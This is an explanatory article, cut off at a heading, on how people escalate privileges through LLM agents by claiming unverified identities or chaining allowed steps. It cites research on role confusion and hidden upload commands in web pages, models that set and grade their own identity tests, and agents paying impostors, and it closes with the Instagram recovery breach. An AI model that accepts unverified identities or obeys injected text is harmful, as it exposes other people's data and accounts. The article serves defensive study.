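# Privilege escalation in LLM agents through claimed identity and chained tasks

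## How an agent gets its authority and where it can be checked

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling outside software, choosing the next step after each one. It can look up records, send messages, edit files or change settings. These actions require permissions, and an agent usually has more of them than the person talking to it. This makes privilege escalation possible, in which a person causes an action they aren't authorized to cause. They can do this without breaking into anything if the agent uses its own permissions for them.

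People can escalate their privileges through an LLM agent by claiming an identity or approval that nobody verifies, or by requesting a series of steps that each look allowed but together exceed what they are permitted to do. National cyber security agencies already treat agent permissions as a practical risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

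For example, a company might use an LLM agent to help staff with computer problems. The agent can read every support ticket, export files, and change who belongs to each access group. Dana, a contractor at the company, is allowed only to read her own tickets.

### The agent loop

Suppose Dana asks the agent why her request for a new laptop has not moved. The following happens:

1. The software that runs the agent builds a prompt. It contains the company's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, and Dana's message.
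2. The model processes the prompt and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software with named arguments. Here it requests the tool for reading a ticket and fills in the number of Dana's ticket.
3. The software carries out the call and gets the ticket back.
4. The software appends the ticket to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces an answer instead of another call.

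Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs text in a fixed format, and other software turns that text into an action. Developers can put a permission check between these two steps.

One request can pass through that gap many times. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent and notes that a single conversation turn could involve hundreds of tool calls. Dana sees her question and the final answer, but the permissions apply at every step in between.

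The model has only the prompt to work from. In Codex, each item in the prompt has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight to give its content. The label records which channel the text came through but doesn't show whether the text is true. If Dana describes her job in a message, the description gets the user label whether she is a contractor or the head of the department.

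### Whose permissions apply

Authentication is establishing who someone is, using evidence from outside the conversation. Authorization is deciding whether a given principal may take a given action on a given resource. A principal is the person or system on whose authority the action happens.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictured each protected object behind a wall with one door and a guard. The guard needs to know which users may enter, and users need a reliable way to identify themselves, usually by presenting something that matches what the guard already knows. On the shared computers of the time, a user typed a name and then a password. The name was only a claimed identity until the password authenticated it. Similarly, when Dana logs in to the company chat with her password, the company has authenticated her, but it still can't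 rely on a job title she types into that chat.

Authentication doesn't settle authorization either. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may identify exactly which agent sent a request without establishing whether that agent may take the requested action for a particular person. They therefore treat a model's choice to call a tool as a proposal that something else has to authorize.

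The problem starts with the agent's login. The ticket system requires credentials before it answers a tool call, and in many companies the agent presents its own, from a service account, which is a login that belongs to a piece of software. The ticket system correctly authenticates the account, correctly determines that it may read every ticket, and returns whichever ticket the call names. None of these steps uses Dana's identity, so the ticket system can't check whether Dana may read the ticket.

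Companies set agents up this way for convenience. In an article it contributed to The Hacker News, the vendor Wing Security explains that one shared agent serves many people across many systems, so its owners tend to give it long-lived credentials that cover more than any single user needs. The logs then show the agent's name, not the requester's. Wing sells a product for this problem and may overstate how common it is, but the mechanism follows from how logins work. Saltzer and Schroeder already had a term, "protection group", for a principal that several individuals use, and they defined a principal as the unit of accountability. A company whose staff all act through one service account can therefore hold little more than the account itself accountable.

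Service accounts long predate agents and caused less worry of this kind. A nightly backup program may have a very powerful login, but it does the same thing every night and nobody can persuade it to do something else. Surapani and colleagues contrast a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources fixed in advance, with an agent, which interprets a goal, chooses among tools as it goes, and uses the results of one call to shape the next. The same login therefore gives an agent more power than it gives a conventional program.

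The obvious alternative is for the agent to act with Dana's permissions when it works for Dana. OAuth, the standard by which one application gets limited access to another on a user's behalf, partly allows this because it can tie an agent's access to a particular user. But an ordinary OAuth permission covers something as broad as sending email, without specifying the recipient or the task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, still listed among its open questions how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf and how to bind an agent's identity to a human one. NIST has since summarized the comments it received on the paper, and it invites more on a rolling basis through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

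### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which is built around what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the operators gave it a license to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One day a user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

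Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the operators later added the license.

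He attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the license. It was supposed to use the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way of telling the operating system which one to apply.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the story into a definition with four conditions. Let U be a user and D a deputy. Let *o* be an object, *r* a right over it, such as reading or writing, and Priv(X) the set of object-right pairs that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when:

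1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D exercises (*o*, *r*).

At Tymshare, *o* was the billing file and *r* was writing. At Dana's company, *o* is a colleague's ticket and *r* is reading. Dana lacks the privilege to read the ticket, but the service account has it. If she asks for the ticket and the agent fetches it, all four conditions hold.

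None of the conditions involves a lie. Dana can be truthful about who she is and may not know that the ticket is off limits. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a properly authenticated employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent, which has access for administrative work, runs the query. The requester can also have bad intent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with wide write access that installs security patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions cover both.

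The sources differ on where the fault lies. In the salary case, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* attributes the failure to the agent, which did not recognize that it should act with the user's permissions. Hardy declined to blame the compiler, because the system gave it no way to act on such a recognition. Hardy's view seems more useful for the support agent as described. Even a model that correctly identified Dana's position would have only one login, so it could respect her limits only by declining the request.

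Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a given file. This solved the compiler's problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the changes spread through the system. An agent that serves a whole company would need one for every employee. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorize the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, so a user without a capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

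Marking which authority applies is harder in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output from different places in the code, so a programmer could mark the authority at each one. An agent has no separate places to mark, because the same tool reads Dana's ticket and her colleague's, and the model picks the ticket number at run time from whatever is in the prompt.

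### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles for protection systems, as warnings more than as absolute rules. Two of them bear directly on agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to examine when a privilege is misused. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that violates the principle because it can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

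Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because the job isn't known in advance. Booth and colleagues also list this as an open question. Even with better planning, the support agent's account would allow more than Dana may do, because the agent serves the whole company. The smallest set of privileges that lets it do its job is roughly everything that any of its users might properly ask for. To narrow the privileges further, the company has to fit them to each request.

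Few organizations are near that point even for their existing systems. O'Reilly reports a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners by CyberArk, a security vendor. Only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time privileged access, in which a system grants a powerful permission when a task needs it and withdraws it afterwards, and 91% reported that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

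Saltzer and Schroeder described complete mediation as the principle that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

The ticket system identifies the source of each of the support agent's requests as the service account. This is accurate but unhelpful, because the request began with Dana. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn about systems that check permissions once, at start-up, instead of at each call. An attacker can then exploit a remembered "allow" that is out of date.

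Common software packages for building agents have a related gap. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools or actions an agent has available, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before the call runs. For the support agent, this means the software would confirm that a ticket-reading tool exists, and might confirm that the ticket number has the right format, but it would not check whether this ticket may be read for Dana unless the developer added that check. The audit covers default behavior at fixed versions. Mellafe Zuvic also proposes his own control to fill the gap, though anyone can verify the finding about defaults in the public code.

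### Two ways past Dana's permissions

Suppose the company notices that Dana can get other people's tickets by asking for them. It adds a rule to the agent's standing instructions that only IT managers may see other people's tickets or have group memberships changed. It does not change the service account.

Dana now tells the agent that she is the IT manager and asks it to add her to a group. Given a rule about IT managers and her claim to be one, the model produces the tool call. The service account is allowed to change group membership, so the change goes through. No authentication step compared her claim with the staff directory or with the login she used to reach the chat. The effect outlasts the conversation because Dana's own login now carries the extra permissions, and she no longer needs the agent.

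The other way requires no false statement. Suppose the company's rules let the agent search all tickets for problems similar to the current one, write up how colleagues solved them, and export a file for the person it is helping. Each rule is sensible for a support desk. Dana asks for similar cases, then for a fuller account of them, then for a file. Each call passes when checked on its own, but Dana ends up with a document containing the contents of other people's tickets, which she isn't permitted to read. The effect, meaning the change or disclosure that tool calls cause in the world, exceeds her permissions, although no single step appeared to. The system lacked a check on the combined effect of the steps.

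### Where a check can stand

A tool call on Dana's behalf passes through three places where something could stop it.

The earliest place to check authority is the model itself. Its developers can train it to refuse certain requests, and the company can write rules into its instructions, as in the example above. This kind of check relies on the text in the prompt, which includes what Dana says about herself and whatever else the surrounding software has added.

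The next place to check is the software that runs the model, which receives each tool call before carrying it out. A check here can compare the call with a policy and with the identity of the logged-in user, neither of which has to pass through the model. Mellafe Zuvic describes putting the check inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or at a central gateway that all calls must pass through. Coverage varies by tool. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the call usually reaches the developer's application only after the operation has finished.

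The last place to check authority is the service that owns the data, here the ticket system or the directory of groups. It already checks every request against the permissions of the login it receives, so it can apply Dana's limits only if the call carries her identity in a form the service can verify.

In security engineering, an enforcement point is a place outside the model where software allows or refuses a call. A company can put one in the software that runs the agent, in the service that owns the data, or in both.

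## How a claim of identity turns into a permission

When Dana tells the support agent that she is the IT manager, her claim enters the prompt as user text, and the model infers from it who is asking. If nothing else in the prompt contradicts her, the model will probably respond as it would to an IT manager and request the change to the access group. The group directory receives the request with the service account's credentials and checks only those.

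The call contains an account, a group and a name to add, but it doesn't record that the change depended on Dana being a manager. The directory therefore can't check that claim. The model received the claim but has no way to verify it.

In *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) divide an agent's work into similar stages. Belief is the model's picture of the world, built from whatever is in the prompt. Intention is the plan it forms from that picture, and permission is what the surrounding system lets it do. They argue that permissions usually stay fixed while the reliability of the beliefs behind each action varies. At Dana's company, the service account has the same permissions whether a claim is true or false.

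Three failures can occur along this path. The model may respond as though Dana were the IT manager. It may act on her claim by requesting a tool call that only a manager should get. Or it may copy the claim into an argument, such as a user ID that Dana typed, so that the receiving software treats her assertion as data. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a model can greet Dana as the manager and still refuse to change the group, or look up whatever employee number she gives without mentioning who she is.

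### Why the model can't authenticate anyone

Suppose the company improves its software so that, when Dana logs in, it finds her job in the staff directory and adds a line to the prompt saying that the user is a contractor. Evidence from outside the conversation now supports that line, and nothing supports Dana's claim to be the manager. But the model receives both the line and the claim as text, and it can't repeat or inspect the password check and directory lookup behind the line.

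*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's input as a single stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The stream contains the company's instructions, Dana's message, the tickets the agent has fetched and the model's own earlier output, separated only by role labels.

The labels are fairly hard to forge. In a longer write-up of the work, Ye and colleagues explain that providers insert them automatically and, if a user of a hosted model types one, convert it into ordinary characters. A model that relied on the labels could therefore distinguish the company's statement about Dana from Dana's own, even though it couldn't confirm either.

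### Which role a model assigns to text

Ye and colleagues measured whether models do rely on the labels. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predict some property of the text. To train the probes, they took passages from the web that had no particular speaker and wrapped each passage in five different labels: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. The words were the same every time, so a probe could learn only the effect of the label. For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the probe's score for the user role, which they call Userness, is:

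Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

They defined a score for each of the other roles in the same way, then applied the probes to conversations in which they had changed the labels but kept the words.

One was a short exchange about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% for the reasoning role, and with all labels removed it scored 83%. When the researchers labeled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user. Writing style had the same internal effect as the label, and more influence when the two disagreed.

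The result held for 200 real conversations across four models. The researchers took text that users had written and relabeled it as tool output, which should have brought its Userness close to zero. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

Simply stating where a text came from had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarize and hid in them a command to upload a private file, which they framed in 212 ways. Framings that declared that the command came from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest.

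A separate experiment makes it less likely that this correlation only shows that some framings are more persuasive. The researchers inserted text that imitated a model's own reasoning and argued for a harmful request. When another model rewrote the argument in a different style with the same content, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, according to the later write-up, but Ye and colleagues think they do so by treating text that resembles their own reasoning as suspicious, still without tracking where it came from. The probes covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest models.

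The confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude produces text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. An agent that needs a person's approval could therefore end up approving its own action.

All of these measurements concern confusion between channels, whereas Dana lies within her own channel. Her message has the user label, and the model may correctly process it as user text. But there is no label for "contractor" or "IT manager", so the model can only infer her job from content. In the experiments, models relied heavily on content even when a label was available to correct them.

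### A test that the model sets and grades

A model can reject a user's claim of identity and still accept it a few messages later. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told four chat assistants that the user had been on their development team, and asked whether they could verify this from the conversation alone. They also ran a longer version of the procedure on a fifth model, Llama 3.2, on their own computer. All five models declined to accept the claim without evidence.

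Abbas and Xu then asked the model for ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. If the model produced the questions, they sent back detailed answers and asked it for a verdict. They had prepared the answers without the model under test, using public documentation and general engineering knowledge. They never supplied a login, an employee record or any other outside evidence.

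| Model | Bare claim | Response to the request for a test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Rejected | Refused to set one | Could not verify |
| ChatGPT | Rejected | Tested knowledge only | Could not verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Rejected | Set and graded a test | Accepted the identity |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Rejected | Set and graded a test | Accepted the identity |
| Llama 3.2 | Rejected | Set and graded a test | Accepted the identity |

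Claude refused because it could ask about internal details but had nothing authoritative to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked its questions but never confirmed the claim, maintaining that good answers would demonstrate knowledge, not identity. Qwen judged that the answers went beyond ordinary public knowledge, declared the user "verified" and welcomed them back. Mistral asked about undisclosed datasets and proprietary metrics and also declared the user "verified", although it had no records to check the answers against. Llama concluded in its own words that the user was its original developer.

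The procedure is circular. Write M for the model, U for the user, R for the claimed role, Q for the questions and A for the answers. Abbas and Xu set out the steps as follows:

M(R) → Q

U(Q) → A

M(Q, A) → Auth_M(U, R)

The last term means that the model treats U as having role R. A password check works because the computer already has something to compare the password with. Here the model chose the questions, set the standard for a good answer and graded the result. When it has no correct answer to compare a response with, it can judge only whether the response sounds right.

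Harder questions wouldn't fix this, because nothing ties a correct answer to a particular person. The answer could come from public documentation, a leak, a colleague or another language model. An impostor with a good technical education might well do better than a real developer who worked on something else.

Abbas and Xu next asked Qwen and Mistral whether the verdict changed what the user could do. Both answered that the user had gained no new tools, no access to private systems and no relaxed safety rules. Llama did change its account of itself, claiming to see hidden settings and details of its infrastructure. Several of these details conflicted with the Windows computer it was running on, so Abbas and Xu classify them as unsupported claims rather than leaks. Llama still refused requests for server names, passwords to other services and similar secrets.

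They conclude that false authentication and privilege escalation are distinct outcomes. The distinction is right, and an incident investigation should establish which of the two took place. The experiment is weaker evidence that accepting a false identity is harmless, because no tools ran in these conversations and the models had no permission to misuse. Qwen and Mistral produced statements about access, which aren't the same as a record of refused tool calls. The study also reports a single outcome for each of five models and gives no version for ChatGPT or Claude. It shows that a model can move from "cannot verify" to "verified" through its own statements, but not how often this happens.

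The verdict becomes more dangerous once other software stores it. Abbas and Xu give the example of a generated summary that records the user's role as developer and status as verified. A later step can treat this as established. The same can happen when a summary merely drops the word "unverified" from a claim.

### From belief to action

Researchers have to look at what the tools did to find out whether a claim of identity leads to action. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) includes customer support tasks in which someone spoofs an identity. After each run, a program inspects the refund log and records a failure if it contains a refund without verification. The check ignores what the agent told the customer, so it catches an agent that asks for proof but issues the refund without it.

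Across the benchmark's eight domains and 14 models, attacks succeeded in 26.9% of runs without an active user and 41.1% of runs with one. A conversation seems to give an attacker more opportunities than a fixed task does. But the figures don't isolate the effect of a false identity claim, because the two set-ups differ in several ways and the domains include phishing, poisoned documents and other attacks that have little to do with identity.

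*Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the claim itself. It tested nine open-weight models as monitors, which decide whether to approve an action. Adding an unsupported statement that someone had authorized the action raised approval of harmful items from 15.6% to 29.8% on one benchmark, and of unsafe items from 53.0% to 73.5% on another. Approval rose for all nine models. When the claim was verified, approval rose much less, by another 6.6 and 2.8 percentage points.

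*KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 93 retail tasks to test whether a model catches a false claim of identity when it has a record to compare the claim against. A simulated customer gives an email address that matches a record in the shop's database and a name that clearly doesn't. The agent's instructions require a consistent email address, name and postal code before it discloses anything or changes an order. To pass, the agent must notice the mismatch and keep the protected data out of the conversation. The nine models passed between 12% and 73% of the tasks.

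Some of the models were small or older, and the benchmark also fails an agent that discloses nothing but never points out the conflict. Even so, this problem is easier than Dana's, because the evidence was in the database, the agent had a tool to fetch it, and the instructions specified what to compare. Lyu and colleagues observed cases where the agent missed a mismatch and, as a result, queried or revealed protected records. They recommend that deployed systems enforce authentication and permissions in ordinary software, regardless of how well the model reasons.

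Newer models also act on impostors' requests. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests personal agents against impostors who support their claims with forged images, videos and apps. In one case, Claude Opus 5 made a simulated $7,000 retirement contribution after it received a forged dashboard and a matching application. In a family travel scenario, GPT-5.6-Sol submitted a simulated booking payment of $2,400 without calling the concierge. Qwen 3.8 Flash faced a version of that scenario at a different level of the benchmark, so the two results aren't directly comparable. It called the real spouse, who denied making the request, and it paid nothing. Qwen avoided the payment because it got evidence from someone the impostor did not control.

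An agent that rejects every claim would avoid these losses, but it would also turn away people who are telling the truth. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that received an email appealing to authority and urging them to distrust their established contacts. Both refused and congratulated each other on spotting the manipulation. Neither seriously considered that the email might be genuine. They also had no good way to find out, because their means of checking identity were on the same platforms that an attacker might have compromised. The agents may have been right to refuse, but they based their decision on the message's style without authenticating its sender.

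### When the claim becomes an argument

Dana can get a colleague's tickets without calling herself a manager, by asking for "my tickets" and giving the colleague's employee number. The model puts the number into the user ID argument, and the ticket system returns the tickets under that number. The model may never output anything about Dana's identity, and a reviewer who searches the conversation for a false job title will find none.

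Web developers have long known this flaw as an insecure direct object reference. An application takes an identifier from the requester and looks up the record without checking whether the requester is allowed to access it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, include it among the older vulnerabilities that attackers can now reach through a language model. They point out that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a back-end service that already lacked a check, rather than creating the weakness itself.

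The usual repair is to validate the identifier. The service compares the argument with the list of records that the caller may use, and refuses anything else. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain why this isn't enough when a model fills in the argument. Let *p* be the principal whose credentials the service receives, and let E(*p*) be the set of customers whose data *p* may use. If text in the prompt can influence which customer *t* the model names, the data within reach is:

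Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in E(*p*)

In words, the model can be led to fetch any data that the credentials cover, even if the current task needs only a small part of that data. Baig and colleagues had in mind a manager who is entitled to data from several hotels but is working on only one. The problem is worse at Dana's company because the credentials belong to the service account, so E(*p*) covers every employee and the validation passes for any number that Dana types.

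The researchers tested the hotel case with a tool that took a hotel's ID as an argument and correctly checked it. The person giving the task was entitled to data from three hotels but was working on only one, and asked for another hotel's figures with an ordinary business reason. The models requested the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the tool served all 26 requests. Several agents raised a concern about authorization but still provided the figures.

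Three GPT-5.6 models declined in all of the remaining 15 trials. The models also differed when the request came with text styled as a privileged system directive. An earlier GPT model and a Gemini model each complied in 18 of 18 trials, while Claude complied in none of 13 and the GPT-5.6 models in none of 15. A company that relies on its model to resist such text could gain or lose that protection with a model update, without any change to its own permission check. Most of the groups are small, but the 26 out of 26 result doesn't depend on a sample in the same way, because the tool's code accepts any hotel on the list.

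A tool can instead take the identifier from an authenticated source, such as the login session, so that the model does not supply it. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, takes a similar approach in its simulated billing line. A verification tool compares the caller's details with the records, and the account tools do not work until this check succeeds. Later tool calls use the verified account and ignore any account number from the model.

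### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can respond to much of this by training models to give more weight to where text comes from. They usually do so by teaching an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority among the channels in a prompt. OpenAI's order, from highest priority to lowest, is system messages, developer messages, user messages, and the results of tool calls.

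Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles from highest priority to lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A model should follow a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. To train GPT-5-Mini to do this, Guo and colleagues wrote simple high-priority instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret, and had a second model search for lower-priority messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break them. A short program graded each response, and the training rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the higher-priority instruction. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model wouldn't learn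 to refuse everything.

The training worked well by the standards of the field, raising average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the model monitored the output. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original. However, accuracy on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%.

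Smaller models are less reliable at following the ranking of instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to reason about each instruction's rank before answering. On tasks where tool output conflicted with higher-ranking instructions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from about 33% to 39%. The training data contained no tool messages, so the model had to generalize from other kinds of conflict.

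The order of priority that models follow may also differ from the one their developers intended. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested nine older models, over 916 runs, on conflicting instructions from different places in a coding agent's prompt. System prompts, project files and user instructions tied for the highest average priority, ahead of tool descriptions. The test used only four artificial conflicts, and three of the nine models didn't exactly match the order found across all nine.

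It's also unclear what a model learns when its scores improve. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training can teach superficial cues instead of a real distinction between roles. They proposed changing how the model encodes each token's position to make the boundaries clearer. Ye and colleagues likewise attribute much of current models' resistance to familiarity with known attacks. Guo and colleagues have some evidence against this for their own model, which also improved on attacks and kinds of task absent from its training. They didn't measure its internal representation of roles, so the two accounts could both be true.

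Even perfect training on the hierarchy wouldn't teach a model to check Dana's claim. She and the real IT manager both write in the user channel, so the hierarchy ranks their messages equally. Her claim doesn't conflict with the company's rule either, since the rule allows IT managers to have group memberships changed and she says she is one. Under the procedure above, her request is incompatible with the rule only if the model has already concluded that she isn't an IT manager, and the hierarchy has no step for establishing that.

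The training becomes useful once other software has authenticated Dana. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a level for each user's settings and permissions, above that user's messages and below the developer's instructions. The company could put Dana's job title from the staff directory at that level, and a well-trained model would then usually follow the directory when Dana contradicts it. Abbas and Xu also let an application show the model authenticated facts that neither the user nor the model can overwrite, but they want sensitive tools to authorize each action independently of the model. Guo and colleagues' results support this separate authorization, because persistent attackers still got past the trained model on more than one task in ten.

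## Three systems that acted on a claimed identity

Dana's company is invented, but working systems have failed in much the same way. In April and May 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. A few months earlier, a security researcher found that an outsider could run a company's ServiceNow agents as any of its employees. In February 2026, researchers trying to misuse a group of live agents took control of one by copying its owner's name.

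In all three cases, someone impersonated another person, and the system accepted something as evidence of the claimed identity. The details of that evidence matter more than the wording of the requests because they show which check was missing and what would have fixed the flaw.

### Instagram account recovery

Authenticating someone during account recovery is hard because the people who need it have lost the usual evidence of who they are. The service has to rely on something else it already holds, typically an email address or phone number that the owner registered earlier.

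Meta, which owns Instagram, gave some of this work to an AI agent, a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that it announced in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). The assistant could act on requests as well as answer questions. The announced actions included password resets for Facebook, with Instagram to follow. Meta had already begun offering the assistant to some people in the US and Canada who couldn't log in to either service.

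Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes what went wrong. A person who couldn't get into an Instagram account could ask a tool named High Touch Support to email a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the person gave differed from the one on the account. It didn't compare the two properly and sent the link to the address the person gave, so whoever received it could set a new password.

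The attackers' own video shows a slightly different sequence, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The assistant linked a new email address to the account and sent a one-time code there, which allowed a reset. The attackers also made their internet connection appear to come from the victim's home area. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) connects this with Meta's earlier statement that its systems had become better at recognizing familiar devices and locations.

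The requester claimed "this is my account", and the system had two pieces of evidence for it, a location and an emailed code. Location is weak evidence because it fits everyone in the area and is easy to fake. The code proves that the requester can read mail at a certain address, which is useful in ordinary account recovery because the owner registered that address beforehand. Here the requester had supplied the address moments earlier, so the code proved only that they controlled their own mailbox. As in the identity tests that Abbas and Xu's chat assistants graded for themselves, nothing compared the claim with an earlier record. This made the recovery system, which could issue a reset link for any account, a confused deputy.

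#### The number of accounts

Meta also had to notify Maine. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a breach date of April 17 and a discovery date of May 31, more than six weeks later. Engadget cites reporting by the news site 404 Media that people on the messaging service Telegram had discussed the flaw since March, so the gap may have been longer.

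Meta treats the 20,225 figure as an upper bound, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026). The Nebraska letter says the company counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorized person had probably entered. Some of those resets may have come from the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the first report on the Maine notice, instead gives the figure as "at least 20,225", which makes it a lower bound.

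In the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, Isaac and Tan (2026) reported a larger number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, based on internal Meta documents. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. The article's count is probably compatible with the figure Meta gave Maine, which is close to the number of breached accounts. Attackers may have obtained a reset for the other 14,000 without getting in, but Isaac and Tan don't explain the difference.

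The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and that of a senior US Space Force official. Attackers posted political messages from both. Others wanted short user names, and according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said they had taken some with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. The attackers could also access private messages, birth dates and contact details, and Meta said it couldn't determine what anyone had viewed.

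#### A failed code path or a manipulated chatbot

Meta and its critics disagree about what failed. In the letter, Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate code path. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told The New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent wasn't the cause.

Most of the coverage gave a different account of the breach. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) describes attackers who talked the chatbot into handing over accounts, and reports that experts classed the attack as prompt injection, in which text in the prompt leads a model to act against its developers' intentions. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that people can talk human support staff into giving them access to someone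 else's account, and that AI bots are just as eager to help.

Meta's account of the mechanism seems more convincing. The attackers requested the service the tool was built to provide, but gave the wrong address. If the system would send a link to any address, the attackers didn't have to persuade the model of anything, and a web form that also failed to check the address would have sent the same links. A more cautious model would have helped only if it had access to the address on file, and Meta did not explain in the letter whether it did.

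But "the tool worked properly" is true only if "the tool" means the assistant without the code that sent the links. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters, "The model was given privileged actions without privileged access controls." This is compatible with Meta's description of the bug. Meta connected an agent to password resets, and nothing between them reliably checked whose account it was. That was Meta's design decision, whether it is classed as an AI problem or an ordinary software problem.

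Human support staff can also be a weak check on identity. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity first. That may be right, but the article also lists bribed telecom employees among the older ways of stealing user names.

#### Did two-factor authentication hold?

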